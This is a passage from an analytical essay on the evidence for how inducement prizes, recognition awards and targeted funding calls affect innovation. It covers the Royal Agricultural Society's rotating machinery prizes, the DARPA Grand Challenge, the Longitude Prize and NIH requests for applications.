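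Two cases are weak evidence, so Hoelzemann and colleagues looked at several thousand diseases in a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They called a link a breakthrough if its score was in the top 10 per cent, medium if in the next 30 per cent and low otherwise. They compared diseases whose best link before 2000 was medium with those whose best link was low.

They summarise the result as a 16 percentage point lower chance of a breakthrough and a delay of 2.8 years where the early lead was medium. Their main estimates for all diseases are smaller, at 10.5 points and 1.7 years. The 16-point figure matches their result for the quarter of diseases with the fewest researchers, where the delay was 2.5 years. They found no significant effect in the quarter with the most researchers, and they take this as support for the idea that competition helps. However, that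 estimate is very imprecise, and the estimated delay was 2.3 years, almost the same as in the quarter with the fewest.

One objection is that diseases with medium early leads may differ from the others in ways that make breakthroughs harder. To address this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used an *instrumental variable*, a factor that changes the early leads but should not affect the outcome in any other way. They chose genes that humans share with laboratory mice, which are cheaper to study and which scientists began publishing on 2.6 years earlier on average. If many of the shared genes happen to have a medium link to a disease, researchers are likely to find a medium lead early simply because those genes are convenient to study. Seven of the 27 candidate genes with a mouse counterpart had a medium link to Tangier disease, compared with two of 23 for Gardner syndrome.

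This method gives a much larger estimate, in which a medium lead reduces the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points and delays it by almost 16 years. But the comparison group now includes diseases that already had a breakthrough by 2000, which the simpler comparison kept separate, so the two estimates measure different things. The instrument may also be invalid. A disease with many medium genes has fewer places left for a high-value one, so some of these diseases may have had less to find. Hoelzemann and colleagues partly address this by looking only at diseases where someone eventually found a high-value gene. Early medium leads were still associated with longer delays in that group, although this check does not use the instrument.

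Within each disease, the number of new genes that researchers examined per paper fell by 24 per cent relative to the average after the first medium lead, and it had not been falling beforehand. This is perhaps the most convincing evidence, though it shows more directly that the search narrowed than that a breakthrough was lost. The database's scores also summarise decades of evidence, so a gene now rated medium may have looked excellent, or hopeless, to those who first studied it.

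A research roadmap, unlike a revealed gem, is usually based on guesses. If its authors recommend the best direction, others gain by following. If they recommend a merely good one, they may discourage work that would have found something better, and they often cannot tell which they have recommended. Hoelzemann and colleagues suggest that funders should pay for broad maps of a whole area, such as the Human Genome Project, so that no single lead stands out just because somebody studied it first.

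### Field experiments on contests

Contests offer a reward as well as publicity, and organisers can randomise the rules. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, worked with a large life sciences company to run an innovation contest with 184 participants. Some competed for a single prize and others for the same total sum divided among the ten best entries. The single prize produced significantly more novel entries, and the difference was larger for teams than for people working alone. One likely reason is that a safe, competent entry can finish in the top ten but will rarely come first.

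Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, randomised when competitors in a computational biology contest could see each other's work. Some could read and reuse rivals' solutions during the contest, and others only after it had ended. Early disclosure reduced participation and effort, but it produced better solutions because people built on good work. It also led competitors to try a narrower range of approaches. Early disclosure is therefore worthwhile when the first good approach is close to the best one, but it may speed up progress in the wrong direction when that approach is a dead end.

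The best evidence on the number of entrants comes from contest records, without randomisation. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) studied nearly 10,000 software contests and found that people tried less hard when they faced more rivals. On the most uncertain problems, however, extra entrants improved the best result, since any one of them might find an unusual solution. A sponsor who cares only about the best entry, and does not count the losers' time, therefore has less reason to worry about crowding on an uncertain problem than on a routine one.

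People could finish the tasks in all of these contests quickly, often in their spare time. A chemist who takes up a grand challenge may have to abandon ten years of expertise for a problem that could take another ten. None of the experiments randomised a decision of that size or followed a whole field long enough to see whether it reached a goal sooner, so the evidence on that has to come from prizes and programmes that were not randomly assigned.

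## Prizes offered in advance

The longest statistical record of inducement prizes comes from farm machinery. The Royal Agricultural Society of England offered prizes for ploughs, reapers, steam engines and other equipment almost every year from 1839 to 1939. From 1856 to 1872 it rotated the prize categories on a fixed schedule, so it could not choose them to suit the latest invention. Modern prizes are larger and more famous, but researchers know much less about what would have happened without them.

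### A century of farm machinery

The society held its show in a different place each year. A year before each show, it published a list of the machines it wanted and the money or medals it would give for them. Its engineers tested the entries, often on working farms. For the ploughing trials, one engineer invented an instrument that measured how hard the horses had to pull. The judges could withhold a prize if no machine was good enough, or add one for an invention nobody had expected.

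*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) uses records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards. The cash prizes were worth about a third of the price of one winning machine, and in 1848 manufacturers complained that even winners did not recover their expenses. Manufacturers probably entered for the publicity, since half the shows drew at least 100,000 visitors and winners could advertise the organising society's approval.

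Brunt and colleagues used patents to test whether the prizes led to more inventions. They checked the entries by hand against more than 900,000 British patents and found a match for about 18 per cent. If the prizes encouraged invention, the effect should appear in the year of the show. Inventors filed more of these patents in that year than in any other, and among the entries that had a patent but won nothing, 29 per cent had an application from that year.

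They then counted all British patents for ten types of machine, whether or not the inventor had entered a contest, and modelled the number for each type in each year roughly as follows:

log(expected patents) = *a* × log(prize money) + *b* × medals + type + year + trend

The "type" term accounts for some types of machine attracting more patents than others every year. The "year" term accounts for good and bad years for machinery as a whole, and the trend accounts for types whose patents were rising or falling anyway. An extra medal multiplies the expected number of patents by e^*b*, so an estimate of 0.077 for *b* means 8 per cent more patents.

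Brunt and colleagues found no detectable effect of money or medals on patents over the whole century, or from 1853 to 1880, when the cost of a patent stayed the same. Their evidence that prizes encouraged invention comes from the years of the rotation.

### The three-year rotation

By the mid-1850s the society had more entries than it could test. In 1855 it divided farm machinery into three groups and tested each one every third year. Machines for tillage and drainage came first, then those for cultivating and harvesting crops, then those for preparing crops for market or food for cattle.

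A schedule like this keeps a sponsor from picking topics that are already advancing quickly. In 1868 the society's own journal published a complaint about the schedule, arguing that the society should look out for advances rather than wait two years to announce them.

The table gives the main estimates for 1856 to 1872. Owners had to pay £50 by the end of the third year to keep a patent in force, so renewal suggests that the invention had some value. "Unclear" marks estimates that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

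| Change in the prize schedule | Entries | Patents | Renewed patents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more medal of any kind | no change (unclear) | 8% more | 18% more |
| One more gold medal | 144% more | 16% more | 23% more |
| One more gold medal, allowing for prize money | 11% more (unclear) | 12% more | 15% more (unclear) |
| Twice as much prize money | 12% more | under 1% more | about 1% more (unclear) |

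Medals seem to have affected patenting more than money did. Over the whole century, doubling the number of cash awards raised entries by about 23 per cent, while doubling their average value slightly reduced entries. Brunt and colleagues conclude that inventors wanted a seal of quality to show buyers.

However, the results are not fully consistent. If the society tended to choose fashionable machines when it was free to choose, the estimates for the other years should have been too high, but they are close to zero. One possible explanation is that the rotation gave inventors longer notice. Another is that the society often used its freedom to help machines that were lagging behind, as it did when English reapers proved far inferior to American ones, which would hide some of the benefit. Oddly, an extra medal also increased patents but not entries.

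The estimates for gold medals are based on only the 16 that the society announced in the century. With only ten types of machine to compare, the usual tests also tend to understate the uncertainty. The rotation makes a positive effect believable, but the size of the effect could easily be quite different from the figures in the table.

### More inventions or better timing?

The rotation removes the problem of fashionable topics, but an inventor who knew that ploughs would come up the year after next could delay a patent until then. Suppose inventors would normally file 100 plough patents a year, but hold back five in each of the two years before a plough contest and file them in the contest year. The yearly totals would be 95, 95 and 110. The contest year would be 16 per cent above the others, which matches the estimate for a gold medal, but the three-year total would still be 300.

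Brunt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. They also cannot tell how many inventors patented their machines only because showing them in public exposed them to copying. Other biases run in the opposite direction, since a prize may have prompted inventions that nobody patented, or that led to further inventions years later.

Brunt and colleagues repeated the analysis for inventors who held agricultural patents but never entered the society's contests. An extra medal was again followed by about 8 per cent more patents, and a gold medal by 36 per cent more renewed patents. These inventors could not win, so the prize cannot have been their motive. Brunt and colleagues suggest that they learned from the schedule which machines would be in demand. This is the closest that research on prizes comes to measuring the effect of merely naming a target. But the society was an unusually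 good guide to what farmers would buy, and a manufacturer who never entered might still have held back a new plough until the year when farmers were thinking about ploughs.

Prizes could also redirect inventors from one type of machine to another. Of the 705 people who entered contests during the rotation, 454 entered at least twice, and 95 of those changed to a different type of machine. Brunt and colleagues found no sign that larger prizes or more medals made people more likely to change the type of machine they entered or what they patented.

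The 2011 paper therefore concludes that redirection "cannot" explain the increase in patents. Copies of the later journal article's abstract differ on this. *Economics of Innovation* (2012), a blog post from the month of publication, quotes a version that still has "cannot". A bibliography entry for Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), *Inducement prizes and innovation*, gives a version in which redirection explains part of the increase. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because the tests were too imprecise to show that nobody switched and could not detect an engineer who had left textile machinery to work on threshing machines.

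### The DARPA Grand Challenge

The US military's race for driverless vehicles is one of the few modern prizes that anyone has studied with a comparison group. In 2004, the best vehicle covered only 7.32 miles of the 142-mile course, according to *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024), a theoretical paper on contests. DARPA, the military's research agency, doubled the prize to $2 million and held a second race 18 months later. Defense Media Network reports that four teams completed the 132-mile desert course and Stanford University won. The number of teams that applied rose from 106 to 195.

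This was remarkable progress, but both races took place after DARPA had announced the contest, so comparing them cannot show how quickly the teams would have improved without it. The military also had reason to pay for this research whether or not it held a race. According to SPIE's *DARPA Challenges Drive Dual-Use Innovation*, the challenge grew out of a defence bill for 2001, which called for a third of operational ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015.

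Sigurdson's 2021 doctoral dissertation compared scientists who took part in the 2005 race with similar scientists who did not. It used matching and difference-in-differences on data covering more than 1,600 people. In the ten years after the race, participants had 31 per cent more distinct coauthors a year than expected from the comparison group. They were also more likely to write with people from other disciplines.

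A broader network could well help a field, because a driverless car needs people who understand sensors, software and vehicles. But the number of coauthors also rises when teams grow without producing more. Scientists chose whether to enter, and those who wanted to join a big engineering project may already have been moving towards collaborative work in ways their past publications did not show. The field of driverless vehicles also grew much larger over the same decade, so some participants would probably have found new colleagues anyway.

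No study appears to have estimated when a vehicle would have crossed the desert without the prize, or when driverless cars would have reached ordinary roads. But *A Guide to Challenge Prizes 2026* (2026), which promotes such contests, credits the challenge's entrants with developing driverless cars.

### The Longitude Prize and other famous stories

The same guide wrongly credits extendable brushes, which won a prize from London's Royal Society of Arts in 1802, with ending the use of children to sweep chimneys. British sweeps went on sending boys up chimneys for decades, until Parliament passed an effective law in 1875. The economic historian Zorina Khan thinks that many well-known stories about prizes are similarly misleading, and goes through several in *Inventing Prizes* (2015), beginning with the Longitude Prize.

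In 1714 the British Parliament offered £10,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude, its east–west position, to within 60 nautical miles, and £20,000 for a way to find it to within 30. One approach was to carry a clock that kept the time at a known place and compare it with local time, which a navigator could work out from the sun. The Earth turns one degree every four minutes, so the larger reward required a clock that was wrong by no more than two minutes after a long voyage. John Harrison, a clockmaker with little education, solved the problem in the 1750s after decades of work. He waited until 1773 for a settlement, and even then received only part of the money.

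Khan first objects that the story leaves out the prizes that failed. Spain, Venice and Holland had offered large sums for a solution to the longitude problem and eventually given up. People had also been working on the problem for more than a century before 1714, and anyone who solved it could expect to make a good deal of money without a prize. Someone might therefore have built a suitable clock or found another method anyway.

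She also argues that the British prize, which was never officially won, was badly run. Some of its administrators hoped to win it themselves. One competitor, Zachariah Williams, accused the astronomer who examined his work of stealing his design, and became so secretive that nobody could properly judge what he had achieved.

Brunt and colleagues view the prize more favourably. They accept that Harrison had a long and bitter dispute over the money, but say the £20,000 encouraged competition and technical development. As Khan concedes, a prize can have this effect even if the sponsor never pays, because inventors decide what to work on when they hear the offer. The earlier offers abroad may have failed because clockmaking was not yet good enough, so their failure does not prove that money was useless in Britain.

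The offer probably attracted inventors and may have helped keep Harrison at work for so long. But nobody knows how many years it saved, and the earlier failures suggest that money alone could not produce a clock beyond the skill of the time.

Khan adds that when a sponsor refuses to pay, inventors who hear about it have less reason to trust the next offer. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences offered a prize for a way to make soda from common salt. Nicolas Leblanc found one but never received the money, and the revolutionary government took his factory. In 1810 Napoleon offered a million francs for a machine to spin flax. Philippe de Girard built one but did not get the prize either.

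Other famous prizes named goals that inventors were already pursuing. Napoleon III offered a reward for a cheap substitute for butter, and Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès won it with margarine. *Inventing Prizes* (2015) points out in its journal version that many people were looking for such a substitute, and that the buyers of his Dutch and American patents made the improvements that turned margarine into a commercial product. Two British inventors, Alexander Parkes and Daniel Spill, had worked on materials similar to celluloid before John Hyatt patented his replacement for ivory billiard balls.

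Khan searched the French records and found that Louis Daguerre never held a patent on photography in France. Economists cite his case as a model for governments buying out patents, on the understanding that France bought his patent in 1839 and let everyone use the process. Daguerre had in fact persuaded the legislature to give him a pension by arguing that nobody could patent his process, and then took out a patent in England through an agent.

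Khan also studied the Royal Society of Arts, which gave prizes long before the agricultural society existed. The Royal Society of Arts was hostile to patents, so people with commercially valuable inventions had good reason to stay away. According to *Prestige and Profit* (Khan, 2017), the society eventually called its own efforts "futile" and began to lobby for better patent laws. The agricultural society let inventors both patent their machines and win medals for them, which may be one reason its prizes appear to have done more good. Khan's cases show how easily a sponsor can take credit for an invention that would have been made anyway, but they do not show that prizes in general have no effect.

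### How much the entrants spend

Supporters of prizes often cite how much competitors invest. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a private suborbital spaceflight, and the aerospace company Scaled Composites won it in 2004. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams entered and spent more than $100 million in total, which is more than ten times the prize. A 2004 estimate by Schroeder puts the spending at 40 times the prize, and the gap between the two figures suggests that nobody has measured it very carefully.

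This looks like a bargain for a sponsor, but the whole sum is a cost to society. As in the earlier example of nine teams competing to make one vaccine, some of the spending may duplicate other teams' work. Losing teams can still learn something useful or sell what they built, so not all of the spending is wasted, but the ratio does not show what share was wasted.

The ratio is also weak evidence that the prize caused the spending. If the 26 teams had equal chances, each could expect to win about $385,000, but they spent nearly $4 million on average. The more a team spends beyond its expected winnings, the less of its spending the prize money can explain. The teams either badly overestimated their chances or mainly wanted something else, such as fame or a share of a future space travel market. Those that hoped to start a business might have invested much of the money without a prize. The contest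 may still have helped them by attracting investors and press coverage, but a high ratio does not show that it did.

Figures for winners alone give the opposite impression. Tweney's *Eyes on the Prize* reports that the leader of Stanford's team estimated its project cost at about $500,000, so the team won about four times what it spent. But if just three other teams spent as much, the four teams' combined spending equaled the $2 million purse.

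Even a successful contest may not produce something its sponsor can use. In 2006 the film rental company Netflix offered $1 million for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. Some 27,000 entrants signed up, Khan reports, and a team reached the target in 2009. Netflix later said that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work needed to deploy the winning method. Its business had also changed, so the target mattered less than it had in 2006.

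### Prizes that nobody won

Lists of well-known prizes make success look more common than it is, because people forget the ones that failed. AI Impacts (2022), a research group, spent 10 to 12 hours compiling a list of prizes for specific technical or intellectual goals. The list contains 18 prizes, not counting a series of newspaper aviation prizes with mixed results. It labels seven "awarded" and the other 11 "ongoing", so none of the 18 had closed without a winner.

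The group says that the list is incomplete, and at least two prominent failures are missing. One is the X Prize Foundation's cancelled genome-sequencing prize. The other is the Google Lunar X Prize, which offered $30 million to private teams that could land a robot on the Moon and drive it across the surface. It expired in 2018 without a winner. Including both would lower the success rate among closed prizes from seven out of seven to seven out of nine. Even that overstates the success rate, because the list counts the Longitude Prize as awarded.

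A prize that nobody wins may still have an effect. SpaceIL, an Israeli team from the lunar contest, kept going after the deadline and reached the Moon in 2019, though its lander crashed. For a 2011 dissertation on the contest, Kay studied the entrants through interviews, questionnaires and documents, and concluded that prizes could increase research and redirect projects that companies already had under way. Entrants can explain why they joined, but they can only guess what they would have done without the prize.

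The agricultural society's records are more informative than lists of famous prizes because they include the prizes it offered as well as those it awarded. It awarded about three-quarters as much prize money as it had announced, and 13 of its 16 gold medals. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves of corn because none of the entries worked well enough. They awarded it the next year to an improved version of an American machine.

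The largest prizes did not always produce a solution. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, describes a £1,000 prize that an agricultural society offered in 1852 for a fertiliser that worked as well as Peruvian guano and cost about £5 a ton. Guano, made of seabird droppings, was an expensive import for British farmers. Demand for a substitute was high and the prize was twice the society's top prize for a steam cultivator, but nobody found one.

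People who plan new prizes usually look at past successes. A report for the IBM Center for The Business of Government bases its advice on three prizes "widely regarded as successful", including the Ansari X Prize and the DARPA challenges. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) proposes 18 milestones to guide AI research and mentions the DARPA race as a precedent for government support. Successful prizes can teach a sponsor how to run a contest, but to decide whether to hold one, the sponsor would also need to study contests that failed and technologies that advanced without a prize.

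### What reviewers have found

Reviewers have repeatedly noted that little of this research examines what would have happened without the prizes. In a review for Nesta, Gök found very few studies of whether inducement prizes led to more innovation. Sigurdson looked for rigorous quantitative studies of large modern prizes and found none that measured any effect on innovation beyond the winning solution.

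In the most recent review, published in July 2026, Challenge Works similarly concludes that evaluators struggle to establish what a prize added, and calls for more studies that measure the effect on innovation. Its business is running prizes, so it would have good reason to mention strong evidence if there were any.

Prizes are hard to evaluate partly because sponsors design each one for a particular problem, so evaluators have few similar cases to compare. The agricultural society made comparison possible by offering many small prizes under the same rules for decades. Challenge Works points out that other kinds of support for innovation are hard to evaluate for many of the same reasons, so the lack of evidence does not show that prizes work less well than grants.

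## Recognition prizes and the growth of topics

Recognition prizes honour work already done. There are enough of them for researchers to compare thousands of prizewinning topics with similar topics that did not win a prize.

The 40 per cent increase in papers used in the earlier example comes from the largest such comparison. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, gathered records of 405 prizes awarded 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They followed 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines from ten years before the prize to ten years after it.

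### Matching topics with and without prizes

Prizes usually go to people, so Jin and colleagues had to decide which topics each prize honoured. They included every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, the first of them before the prize. The paper counts came from a database whose software compares each paper's text with Wikipedia's articles on scientific topics.

This rule produces about four topics for every award, although a committee often means to honor a single achievement. Including topics that had little to do with the prize would tend to hide part of any real effect. But the ten papers seem to include papers the winner wrote after the prize. A topic the winner had barely worked on before the prize could therefore qualify because of later work, and scientists tend to stay with topics that are going well. Some of the growth after the prize may therefore come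 from how Jin and colleagues chose the topics.

They matched each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline that had almost the same history. The match covered six yearly measures:

- papers
- citations
- citations to the topic's leading scientists
- scientists continuing to work on the topic
- scientists new to the topic
- "stars", meaning scientists among the most cited 5 per cent in the discipline

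An algorithm chose the comparison topics so that, as a group, they did not differ detectably from the prizewinning topics on any measure in any year up to the prize. It found suitable matches for 96 per cent of the prizewinning topics.

The study compares *Y*, the number of papers on a prizewinning topic in a given year, with *Ỹ*, the average for its comparison topics. The gap is Δ = log *Y* − log *Ỹ*, and the percentage difference is e^Δ − 1. Ten years after the prize, Δ averaged 0.335, or about 40 per cent more papers than the comparison topics. The right-hand column of the table shows the study's regression estimates for the whole decade, converted into percentages.

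| Measure | Gap in the tenth year | Average gap over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 40% | 24% |
| Citations | 33% | 18% |
| Citations to leading scientists | 25% | 21% |
| Continuing scientists | 55% | 31% |
| New entrants | 37% | 23% |
| Stars of the discipline | 47% | 29% |

The gap opened in the year after the prize and kept widening. However, only 60 per cent of prizewinning topics outgrew their own comparison group, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. A prize is therefore a weak predictor of whether a particular topic will grow unusually fast.

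### More papers, but how much more progress?

Jin and colleagues found that after ten years, citations per paper were only about 8 per cent higher in prizewinning topics than in the comparison topics, so most of the growth was in volume. The 8 per cent may overstate the improvement in quality, because a larger topic has more authors who can cite each paper. How much sooner the extra researchers would solve a problem depends on crowding, which the study did not measure.

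The study also did not measure whether whole disciplines produced more after a prize. About 46 per cent of the new entrants were publishing their first scientific paper, and the rest had already published on something else. Most of the beginners would presumably have found another topic if this one had not attracted them. The results are therefore consistent with prizes only redirecting effort within a discipline.

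Extra grants do not seem to explain the growth. Jin and colleagues looked separately at 2,853 prizewinning topics with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Before the prize, these topics had about as much NIH funding as their comparison topics, or slightly less. The number of grants stayed roughly level afterwards, yet the prizewinning topics still grew faster, even when every comparison topic had NIH funding too. This is good evidence that extra NIH grants did not cause the growth, but universities, companies or other funders could have paid for some of the extra work.

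If funding was flat, some of the growth may be relabelling. Scientists can add to a prizewinning topic's paper count by describing existing projects in its language, without changing their experiments. There is a similar doubt about the Wikipedia trial, since wording changed most in introductions.

The winners probably contributed little to the growth. *Resting on Their Laureates* compares winners of the Nobel Prize in medicine with winners of the Lasker Award, another major medical prize. The Nobel winners had published more before their prize, but afterwards their output fell sharply, eventually below that of the Lasker winners. According to *Scientific elite revisited* (2020), Nobel laureates' papers on the honoured topic attracted more citations after the prize, although the laureates often moved to less popular topics.

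### Would the topics have grown anyway?

Jin and colleagues call their comparison "non-causal", but others have been less careful. For example, *Analysis of Collaboration in CS Prizewinning with a Nobel-Turing Comparison* (2025) cites the result as showing that prizes "boost the growth of scientific topics".

The main difficulty with such comparisons is that committees may see promise that does not show in publication counts. Suppose that, among topics with identical records, one in five is about to triple in size and the rest will not grow. Comparison topics chosen without further information would reach 1.4 times their original size on average. If committees picked a topic that was about to triple 48 per cent of the time, prizewinning topics would average 1.96 times their original size. They would end up 40 per cent larger than the comparison topics even if the prizes had no effect.

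Committees would need to be good judges to do this, and some evidence suggests they are. *The distinctive innovation patterns and network embeddedness of scientific prizewinners* (Tian et al., 2025) compared more than 23,000 prizewinners with other scientists whose records were equally strong up to the prize year. The winners' research was more innovative, for instance in combining existing ideas in new ways. A preprint of the study, *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks* (2024), adds that the difference did not grow after the prize. This suggests that committees recognised something that ordinary measures of performance had missed. The study is about people, but committees that can spot unusually original scientists may also spot topics that are about to grow quickly.

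The prizewinning topics pull ahead of the comparison topics just after the prize, but this timing does not show that the prize caused the growth. The two groups were matched to look alike until then, so any hidden difference in their prospects could show up only afterwards. Jin and colleagues checked that the comparison topics had no surge of their own, but that does not address this problem. A better test would be to pretend that each prize came five years earlier and match the topics only up to that date. If the prizewinning topics pulled ahead before their real prizes, foresight in choosing winners would explain at least part of the gap.

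The gap also appeared surprisingly quickly, within a year. A scientist who changes topics because of a prize usually needs longer than that to publish. Relabelling, or growth that was already on its way, could produce a gap that soon.

Topics grew more when the winner had started working on them recently. They also grew somewhat more when the prize was specific to one discipline or came with money, though the association with money was one of the weakest. The first result could mean that a prize helps most while scientists are still unsure about a topic. But young topics may have more room to grow anyway, and the matching did not account for a topic's age.

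Nobody seems to have repeated the topic comparison since 2021 with different data or a stronger design. Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule (2026), in *The "Missing Nobels"*, still rely on it for the claim that topics grow faster after an award, and note that economists have analysed recognition prizes far less than inducement prizes. Prizes probably cause some of the growth, since so much publicity is likely to attract some researchers, but an unknown part of the 40 per cent figure comes from prize committees choosing topics that would have grown faster anyway.

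### Attention taken from the winner's neighbours

A prize can also draw attention away from similar work. In *Status Spillovers*, Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart studied 393 life scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American research charity, appointed as investigators between 1984 and 2003. The appointment is a major honour for a mid-career scientist and brings research funding.

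Reschke and colleagues took the papers each winner published in the two years before the appointment. They used a medical database to find 23,336 older papers on closely related subjects, mostly by other people, and paired each with an unrelated paper from the same journal issue.

Citations to the two groups followed almost the same trend before the appointments. Afterwards, the papers close to the winner's work received about 7 per cent fewer citations a year than expected, and their citations did not recover. The decline was largest for recent papers, and there was none for papers at least seven years old or those by the winner's previous collaborators.

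These papers already existed when the institute chose its winners, so the appointments cannot have changed their quality. Reschke and colleagues tested whether the institute had favoured areas that were about to decline by choosing comparison papers from fields of similar size or maturity, and the loss remained. A causal reading is therefore more convincing here than in the study of topic growth, though the evidence covers only one award in one country.

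This may be partly because readers turned to the winner's papers instead. But some scientists also seem to have avoided the winner's area. Citations from papers in the same narrow area fell by more than 20 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for citations from elsewhere. The papers that still cited the winner's neighbours also had slightly less in common with them than before. Reschke and colleagues suggest that other scientists may see the area as belonging to the winner, or think the prize has settled its main question.

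These results are compatible with the growth that Jin and colleagues found. New researchers could join a broad topic, cite the famous paper and ignore older, closely related work. Reschke and colleagues did not count new papers, so their results don't show whether the topics grew or shrank. But if scientists avoid a winner's immediate area, some newcomers to a prizewinning topic may be working at its edges.

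The effect was positive in the 20 to 30 per cent of fields with the fewest citations, where an appointment brought more attention to the winner's neighbours. A possible reason is that scientists were unsure whether those fields were worth studying, and an award to one person reassured them about everyone's work.

### Awards in Japan, America and London

Japan's experience also suggests that awards do more where there is less activity already. By 1911, organisers had given out 1.2 million prizes, most of them without money, at 8,503 competitions. Nicholas (2013), in *Hybrid Innovation in Meiji, Japan*, found that the prizes strongly increased patenting, especially in less developed prefectures. He found that patenting also rose in neighbouring prefectures, compared with distant ones that had no prizes.

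The competitions averaged about 140 prizes each, so an award can hardly have been rare. It may have worked more like a certificate of quality, and the competitions may have helped people learn about new techniques. Organisers could also have held them where local industry was already improving, so the figures do not show how much an award would achieve by itself.

The spread of knowledge to neighbouring regions may not be typical either. Khan compared patented and prizewinning inventions in a 2014 working paper, *Unpatented Innovations During Early US Industrialization*. The patented inventions clustered geographically, as they would if inventors learned from others nearby, but the prizewinning ones clustered much less. She concluded that prizes were less effective than patents at spreading knowledge.

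In *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, Moser and Nicholas (2013) used the 1851 Great Exhibition at London's Crystal Palace to study publicity more directly. They found that US patenting rose by 40 per cent for prizewinning technologies relative to other exhibits, and the increase remained after they allowed for earlier trends in each technology. They also looked at technologies described on the front page of *Scientific American*, and concluded that publicity for a promising field may be an important reason why prizes encourage invention. The judges and the magazine's editors could both have chosen technologies that would have grown anyway, so the comparison reduces the selection problem but does not remove it.

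### Honouring a success and naming a direction

A recognition prize shows that respected judges think a topic matters and that somebody has already succeeded in it. Newcomers can often start from the winner's methods and have good reason to believe that the work can produce results. A roadmap can also show that respected experts think a topic matters, but many of the directions it recommends have no results to build on. Every topic in the study by Jin and colleagues had both expert endorsement and an earlier success, so their 40 per cent figure cannot show what endorsement would do alone.

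The evidence from Crystal Palace suggests that publicity matters in its own right. The finding that agricultural inventors responded to the English society's prize schedule even if they never entered its contests suggests the same. The gains in little-cited fields after a Howard Hughes appointment suggest that scientists also value the reassurance of another person's success.

A roadmap lists what remains to be done, so it is less likely than a prize to make a problem look settled. It can also come much earlier than a prize. Agarwal and colleagues cite Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn, who began work in 1973 on the rules that let computers on different networks communicate. They received the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, in 2005, when the internet's importance was already widely recognized. Only three of the 99 leading prizes that Agarwal and colleagues identified are restricted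 to early-career scientists or recent work.

If scientists already know about a topic, a recommendation without money would probably attract fewer people to it than a prize would, so 40 per cent is more likely to be too high than too low as an estimate of the recommendation's effect. The figure is a poorer guide to the effect of naming a direction that few people have considered, because committees rarely give prizes for such directions.

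## Funding calls, roadmaps and priority lists

A funder can recommend a research subject with almost no effort or expense, but acting on the recommendation can take a scientist years of work. The NIH, the US medical research funder, often sets money aside for research on a chosen subject. The response to these offers gives a rough idea of how many scientists a roadmap could draw to a subject without paying them.

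### The price of a small change of direction

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied the NIH's requests for applications, which are one-time competitions for research on a subject the agency has chosen. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein 2019), which summarizes an early draft of Myers's paper, describes typical grants of $2 million to $3 million over four years. Scientists don't have to respond to these requests, because they can propose research on any subject through the agency's open competitions.

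Myers paired the calls with about 140,000 scientists who might have applied, producing more than 20 million scientist-call pairs. On average, a scientist had about a 1 in 1,800 chance of applying to a given call.

To measure how far each scientist would have to move, he compared the wording of the call with the wording of the scientist's earlier papers. He used an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. It gives each topic in a document the weight

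*w* = λ × √(1/*f*)

where *f* is how common the topic is across all documents, and λ rises with the number of times this document mentions it. The algorithm multiplies a topic's weights in the two documents and adds up the results for all topics. Rare terms count for more, as in the Wikipedia trial. The product contains 1/*f*, so a shared topic that is a hundred times rarer counts a hundred times as much, other things being equal.

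Applications fell steeply with distance. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the closest 1 per cent of scientists had roughly 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. Closeness also had three to nine times the effect of the sum on offer in the versions of the model that measure both in standard deviations.

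Myers estimates that moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding, meaning the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. A scientist with a 10 per cent chance of winning $2 million (an expected $200,000) would need, for instance, a 20 per cent chance of winning $4 million (an expected $800,000). An early abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the amount needed at an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract gives no dollar figure, but the article's appendix keeps the fourfold estimate.

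One standard deviation is a small change in research topic. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A dengue vaccine in the same animals would be an unusually close next project, and a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be at the average distance. Most outsiders would think of these two projects as the same job, but it would take the fourfold increase to make the second as attractive as the first.

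The estimate may be too high, because NIH staff told Myers that they design calls to fill "portfolio gaps". If scientists had been avoiding those subjects because they were dull or risky, part of the money compensates them for working on an unappealing subject rather than for switching. Politics may make the estimate too low, because members of Congress often ask for research on particular diseases, and lobbying for it tends to be stronger where the scientific prospects are good.

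Targeted grants seem to have been at least as productive as open ones. Myers used each application's distance from the funding cutoff to help separate the effect of a grant from the quality of the applicant. He found no statistically significant difference in how much targeted and open grants raised the standing of the journals where scientists published. In the published abstract, he concludes that the extra cost of targeted research "may be more than offset" because more productive scientists pursue these grants. In the 2018 abstract, he had judged the costs and benefits of the two approaches to be about the same.

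However, Dinerstein reports that many researchers went back to their main interests when the grant ended, and that Myers thought a lasting change of direction would probably need much larger and more sustained funding.

### Naming a topic without paying for it

If a virologist needs four times the expected funding to move from dengue to a different monkey vaccine, a document that offers no funding should rarely persuade one to switch to a more distant topic. It might still do so, mainly if the scientist learns from it that the topic is more promising than it seemed, or expects grants to follow. Expecting grants is often reasonable when a funder publishes the roadmap. For example, funding followed the Genesis challenges within five weeks.

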